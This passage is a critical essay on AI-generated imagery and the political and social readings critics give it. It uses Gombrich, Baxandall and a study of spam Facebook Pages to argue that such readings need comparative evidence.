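Watkins argues that AI imagery suits today's right, especially the far right. Generators offer the prospect of replacing designers and copywriters, who tend to be young, urban and left-leaning, so a politician who uses AI images shows contempt for these workers and solidarity with the technology industry. Watkins also thinks that the right has rejected artistic standards along with reason and humane values, and enjoys pictures for the hurt they cause. On this view, the ugliness of AI images is their main attraction, and the right would be repelled if AI could make competent, surprising and soulful art.

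Other writers make similar diagnoses. *Fascistic Dream Machines*, a London Review of Books piece about the British far right in September 2025, applies Walter Benjamin's argument that fascist aesthetics diverts discontent into activities that don't threaten the powerful. *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, in e-flux, finds "morbid signs of visual pathology" in AI trained on its own output. Like the search for Nigerian raters behind "delve", these symptomatic readings look for a hidden cause, but here the cause is the condition of a whole society.

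In his essay in Bruhn and Weinstock's collection, the media scholar Roland Meyer describes "platform realism", a term he takes from Jacob Birken. Customers expect a realistic AI image to match its description, look plausible, and resemble pictures in older media such as photography and video games. To meet these expectations, developers use programs trained on people's ratings to select attractive training pictures. The resulting images also earn high ratings, which developers can use to adjust the next model. Meyer writes that the people whose ratings count most are mainly white men from the global North. He calls the style structurally conservative, even nostalgic, because a generator can only recombine existing pictures. He concludes that this style is becoming the aesthetic of a new fascism driven by platforms.

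In *Mean Images* (2023), the artist Hito Steyerl compares generated pictures to the composite portraits that the statistician and eugenicist Francis Galton made in the 1880s by superimposing photographs of people he assigned to a type, such as criminals. Steyerl found photographs of herself in LAION, asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl", and got an unflattering portrait. She thinks it approximates how society sees her, "through a filter of average internet garbage".

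The word "mean" fits the mathematics only in part. A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a picture with the smallest average squared error, and the best such estimate implies

estimated picture = average of all pictures that could lie behind the noise, weighted by their probability.

When the noise is heavy, this average is a blur, much like a Galton composite. But generation takes many steps, and each one narrows the range of possible pictures until one sharp picture remains. Steyerl's portrait is therefore one of many the model could have produced, and it could be an unusually unkind one. A series of portraits generated from her name would show what the model usually produces. Portraits of other people her age, some photographed often and some rarely, would show whether the model portrays her differently or draws all rarely photographed faces badly. Even then, the result would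 describe captioned photographs on the web, which are a small and uneven part of how a society sees anyone.

Her essay also contains direct evidence about society that the portrait could not provide, in an interview with someone who reviewed disturbing posts for a living in a large German city. This person's colleagues were all foreigners, and everyone on the floor had at least a master's degree.

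Westbrook is more hopeful about slop. She draws on the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin's account of carnival, in which ordinary people mock authority and turn the usual order upside down. She argues that photographs were never neutral records, since Victorian photographers painted on negatives to slim their sitters' waists, but people kept treating them as proof. She suggests that plainly absurd pictures that look like photographs could teach people to ask who made an image and whose truth it presents. But she also gives a contrary example. In 2024 millions of people saw a generated picture of a crying child, supposedly a victim of Hurricane Helene, holding a wet puppy, and Republicans used it as proof that the Biden administration had failed.

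### The physiognomic fallacy

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from faces. The art historian Ernst Gombrich thought his colleagues did something similar with whole civilisations, and he argued against it for more than six decades. According to *Introductory* (Bakoš, 2009), Gombrich used the name "physiognomic fallacy" for the tendency to see the past in terms of its typical style.

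In his encyclopedia article *Style*, Gombrich (1968) writes that the way someone speaks, writes and dresses seems to form a single personality, but psychologists know it is risky to infer the rest from any one of these, even when they understand the person's background well. Historians nevertheless make this kind of inference about nations and periods they know far less about. They often argue in a circle, calling a tribe's art rigid and concluding that the tribe has a rigid mentality. Gombrich observes that people accept such a conclusion more readily when there is less other evidence, because there is nothing to contradict it.

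Meyer's term "structurally conservative" is open to the same objection as "rigid". A generator is conservative in that it depends on old pictures, while a political conservative wants to preserve or restore certain institutions. Another essay in the same collection, by Katharina Weinstock, describes artists who use the nostalgic look for different ends. Claudia Larcher generated yellowed black-and-white photographs of women as pioneering engineers in the 1960s. Susana Pilar Delahante Matienzo's imaginary historical photographs show Black women dressed as people of high standing. The premise that generators depend on old pictures has also weakened, because some can now fetch pictures from the web while they work. Meyer's account of ratings is stronger, because it describes a mechanism that researchers can examine. That mechanism, or the bias towards common patterns that Manovich describes,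 could explain the glossy look without reference to fascism.

Counterexamples also test such theories. Louis XIV's pompous Versailles and Racine's restrained tragedies belong to the same years, so anyone who thinks one expresses the spirit of the age has to explain the other. Gombrich notes that a historian can always dismiss the awkward case as inessential, but that doing so weakens the theory. Watkins has to explain why Labour, a party he calls "putatively centre-left", made its animal video. He suggests that its leadership regards only conservative values as truly legitimate. That may be so, but it needs evidence other than the video. Otherwise, every AI image from the left would count as support for a theory about the right.

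Gombrich held that a stylistic choice can express something if we can reconstruct the alternatives. A woman who selects a dress for a particular occasion may be presenting herself in a certain role, whereas a labourer who puts on overalls probably isn't aware of choosing. Watkins reasons this way when he compares heads of government with Britain First, a small far-right group. He concedes that the group couldn't justify a full-time designer, so cost is enough to explain its AI images. A president could easily pay for one, which makes the choice to use AI more informative. That choice might show contempt for designers, but a president's staff might also want speed, or believe that odd pictures spread further. Their messages to one another would help identify the motive, as would a comparison with what the same office posted before image generators were available.

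The political meaning of a style can also change. Artists in revolutionary Russia made abstract paintings in the early 1920s. By the 1960s the Soviet authorities were denouncing abstract painting, and in the West it stood for freedom of expression. Gombrich pitied the anti-communist Pole who would have liked to paint a brawny, happy tractor driver, because the communists had already claimed the subject. He concluded that people who interpret styles politically are likely to interfere with what they observe.

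Watkins urges readers to answer the right's AI images with "cringe", hoping to make using them embarrassing. If this led left-wing parties to stop posting such images, an AI image would be a better sign of right-wing allegiance than it was in 2025, but because of the critics' campaign rather than a natural affinity between fascism and generated pictures.

One part of his account does predict that if the right likes AI images because they are bad, it will lose interest as they get better. Westbrook dates a large improvement to March 2025, when the distorted text and malformed hands that used to give generated images away largely disappeared. Six months later, the London Review of Books was still writing about the far right's deepfakes. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, because one essay doesn't show whether the number of deepfakes had risen or fallen.

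### Contracts, sermons and barrels

The art historian Michael Baxandall connected pictures with a society without assuming that an age has a single spirit. *The Period Eye* (Baxandall, 1988), a chapter of a book on fifteenth-century Italian painting first published in 1972, starts with what viewers had learned to do. People interpret what they see using familiar patterns, knowledge of how pictures represent things, and experience of what is plausible, and much of this varies from one society to another.

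Piero della Francesca's fresco of the Annunciation shows the angel Gabriel and the Virgin Mary with a column between them. Someone who knew nothing of Christianity might suppose that both were worshipping the column. Piero's public knew the story, and preachers helped them distinguish its stages more sharply than we do, so he could paint Mary while she is still reserved, before she submits to her destiny, and expect people to notice. Merchants had to calculate the volume of containers such as barrels, and Baxandall suggested, according to The New York Review of Books, that this habit affected both how painters worked and how the public responded.

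Baxandall could make such connections because documents survive, including contracts between patrons and painters, which Engelsberg Ideas' *Michael Baxandall’s Renaissance ecstasy* lists among his sources. A contract, a sermon or a treatise on education is evidence, independent of the paintings, of what a certain public knew and valued. Baxandall then asks what people with that training could have seen in a painting. If he had inferred the merchants' skills from the paintings and then used those skills to explain the paintings, his argument would have been circular in the way Gombrich described.

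The way of seeing that Baxandall describes belonged to the people whose opinion mattered to painters, such as merchants, professional men, princes, courtiers and the heads of religious houses. He says outright that peasants and the urban poor played very little part, so his book is about the habits of a small and mostly prosperous public, largely in Tuscany and central Italy. Critics of slop usually make claims about far larger groups on much less evidence.

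### Who posted the Facebook pictures

For Facebook, the equivalent of a contract is a record of who posted a picture and what they stood to gain. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) assembled some of this evidence in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*. They studied 125 Facebook Pages, which are public profiles for businesses and groups, that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the Pages had a mean of 146,681 followers and a median of 81,000.

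They found that houses or cabins were a common theme on 43 Pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on only 13. The image with the greatest known reach showed a kitchen. With 40 million views, it was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Critics who started with kitchens and cabins might have inferred a housing crisis rather than a crisis of faith.

DiResta and Goldstein sorted the Pages into spam, scam and other creators. Spam Pages typically posted an eye-catching image and put a link in the first comment, often to a website crowded with advertisements. Scam Pages offered products that didn't exist, tried to obtain personal details, or had been taken over from their original owners. The remaining Pages frequently posted generated images without saying so, but showed no clear signs of manipulation. The researchers didn't interview any operators,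 so they inferred motives from behaviour. Dozens of links to the same advertising site are good evidence that someone wants advertising revenue. When a Page only gathered followers, the researchers couldn't tell what its ultimate purpose was.

The captions also suggest a commercial motive rather than a religious one. One picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, was captioned "Made it with my own hands!" and received 209,000 reactions. Operators used variants of that caption for pictures of people with their supposed carvings and drawings, where it made sense. Its use with the crab picture is easier to explain as the reuse of a formula that had worked before than as the expression of a religious idea.

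It isn't clear which society such pictures would reflect. Six Pages that declared a connection with a "Pil&Pet Corporation" had more than 400,000 followers combined and operators in Armenia, Georgia and the United States. The operators of such Pages may know their audience only from its clicks. Their choices are evidence of what they expected Facebook users to react to, which is narrower than what those users believe.

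The reactions are an imperfect measure too. In December 2023, a Page for a touring rock band, with about 9,400 followers, changed its name to "Life Nature" and began posting generated images. The band's booking agent said somebody had hacked it. The Page gained some 300,000 followers in about a week. DiResta and Goldstein regard such sudden growth as suspicious, because operators use fake accounts to make a Page look popular. Some of the apparent enthusiasm for slop may therefore have come from the operators' own fake accounts.

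The comments bear on Westbrook's hope that absurd images will make viewers more critical. Many commenters seemed to think the pictures were real, and some congratulated a child on a painting when both were AI-generated. Others recognised the fakes and posted warnings about scams. DiResta and Goldstein don't give the proportions, and comments come only from people who choose to write them. A proper test would also have to include real photographs, because viewers who learn to doubt everything will spot more fakes but also reject more genuine pictures. Westbrook cares less about detecting fakes than about whether people ask who made a picture and why, so a test of her idea should measure that separately.

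The study's sampling method limits how far its findings generalise. The researchers found Pages through repeated captions, links between Pages, users' complaints and their own Facebook feeds. They identified generated images by visible mistakes, such as a third hand, and by a shared house style. These methods favour careless operators and coordinated groups, and most of the captions were in English. The sample therefore can't show what share of Facebook's generated images come from spammers. It also can't show that generated images tend to be faulty or alike, because the researchers selected Pages for those features.

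### From a model's outputs to a feed

The crab picture proves that some image model could combine Jesus with a crab, and its popularity doesn't strengthen that proof. The picture doesn't show that image models tend towards religious surrealism, because an operator presumably asked for it.

Even when users don't ask for a feature, its share of the images that people see can be far from its share of the outputs. Posting and ranking multiply the odds of seeing it:

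odds among views = odds among outputs × posting ratio × viewing ratio.

The posting ratio is the probability that users post an output with the feature, divided by the probability that they post one without it. The viewing ratio is the average number of views for a post with the feature, divided by the average for a post without it. As an invented example, suppose that 1 output in 1,000 has the feature, that users are 20 times as likely to post it, and that each such post gets 50 times as many views. The odds that a view is of an image with the feature are then 1/999 × 20 × 50, or almost exactly 1, so about half of all views go to these images. A critic who treated the feed as a representative sample of the model's outputs would overestimate the feature's frequency by a factor of about 500.

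Recommended posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% of Facebook feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the increase helped generated images spread. After they clicked on some of these images for their research, more appeared in their own feeds, although they followed none of the Pages. Two colleagues reported seeing such images before they had looked for any. A critic who studies slop on a personal account will likewise see more of it, and may overestimate how common it is.

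Selection can work on small details as well as on subjects. Weinstock describes a picture of Orville and Wilbur Wright that a history-themed Facebook page posted in early 2024. It shows two handsome young men with cheeky smiles, whereas the brothers look solemn in real photographs. The smiles could come from the generator's usual style, from the prompt, or from an operator who made several versions and kept the most appealing one. Finding the picture on Facebook doesn't help us tell which.

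Political images pass through similar filters. Staff choose one picture from several, supporters share it out of enthusiasm and opponents out of disgust, and journalists reproduce the most outrageous examples. Millions of views show that a picture provoked people, but not that they liked it or that it was typical of what the politician posts.

### Comparing parties, countries and periods

Watkins's claim that the right has a special liking for AI images compares the right with other groups, so a list of right-wing examples can't establish it. Suppose a right-wing party publishes 1,000 posts a month and a left-wing party publishes 200, and 5% of each party's posts contain generated images. A critic who collected every example from one month would find 50 from the right and 10 from the left, although both parties use AI at the same rate. To test the claim fairly, researchers would choose the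 parties in advance, draw posts at random from the same months, and have people label the images without knowing who posted them.

Similar comparisons are possible for the other readings.

| Claim | Useful comparison | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI images particularly suit the far right (Watkins) | Parties of the left and right with similar budgets, in several countries | Similar rates of use on both sides |
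| Platform realism is becoming a fascist aesthetic (Meyer) | Far-right accounts, other political accounts, advertisers and hobbyists | The same look, equally common in all of them |
| A generated portrait shows how society sees someone (Steyerl) | Many portraits of many people, set beside surveys of public opinion | Portraits that vary with the available photographs and not with opinion |
| Absurd images make viewers more critical (Westbrook) | People assigned at random to see slop or ordinary photographs for some weeks | No difference in the questions they ask about new pictures |

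Comparing countries helps to separate the effects of politics from those of the image generator. If parties in Argentina, Britain and Israel use the same few generators, their images will look alike even if their politics differ. A national mood would be a better explanation for a feature that differs between countries when the generator and the type of account are the same.

Comparing platforms helps show how ranking affects an image's success. A researcher could post the same images on a service that recommends posts from strangers and on one that shows only posts from accounts people follow, in chronological order. If Shrimp Jesus did well only on the service with recommendations, its success would be stronger evidence about ranking than about faith. The two services would need similar users, because otherwise the difference might come from the audiences.

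Claims that slop reflects the current state of society also need evidence from earlier periods. DiResta and Goldstein point out that Macedonian teenagers made money in 2016 by using sensational false news to draw Facebook users to websites with advertisements. Several of the Pages they studied were older than the popular image generators and had mostly posted clickbait links before switching to generated pictures. The business therefore existed before the generators, which gave it cheaper illustrations. A researcher could test whether public taste changed as well by comparing reactions to the religious and sentimental pictures on such Pages before and after 2022, allowing for changes in ranking and for fake followers. Facebook's records of views and removed accounts would make that comparison much easier.
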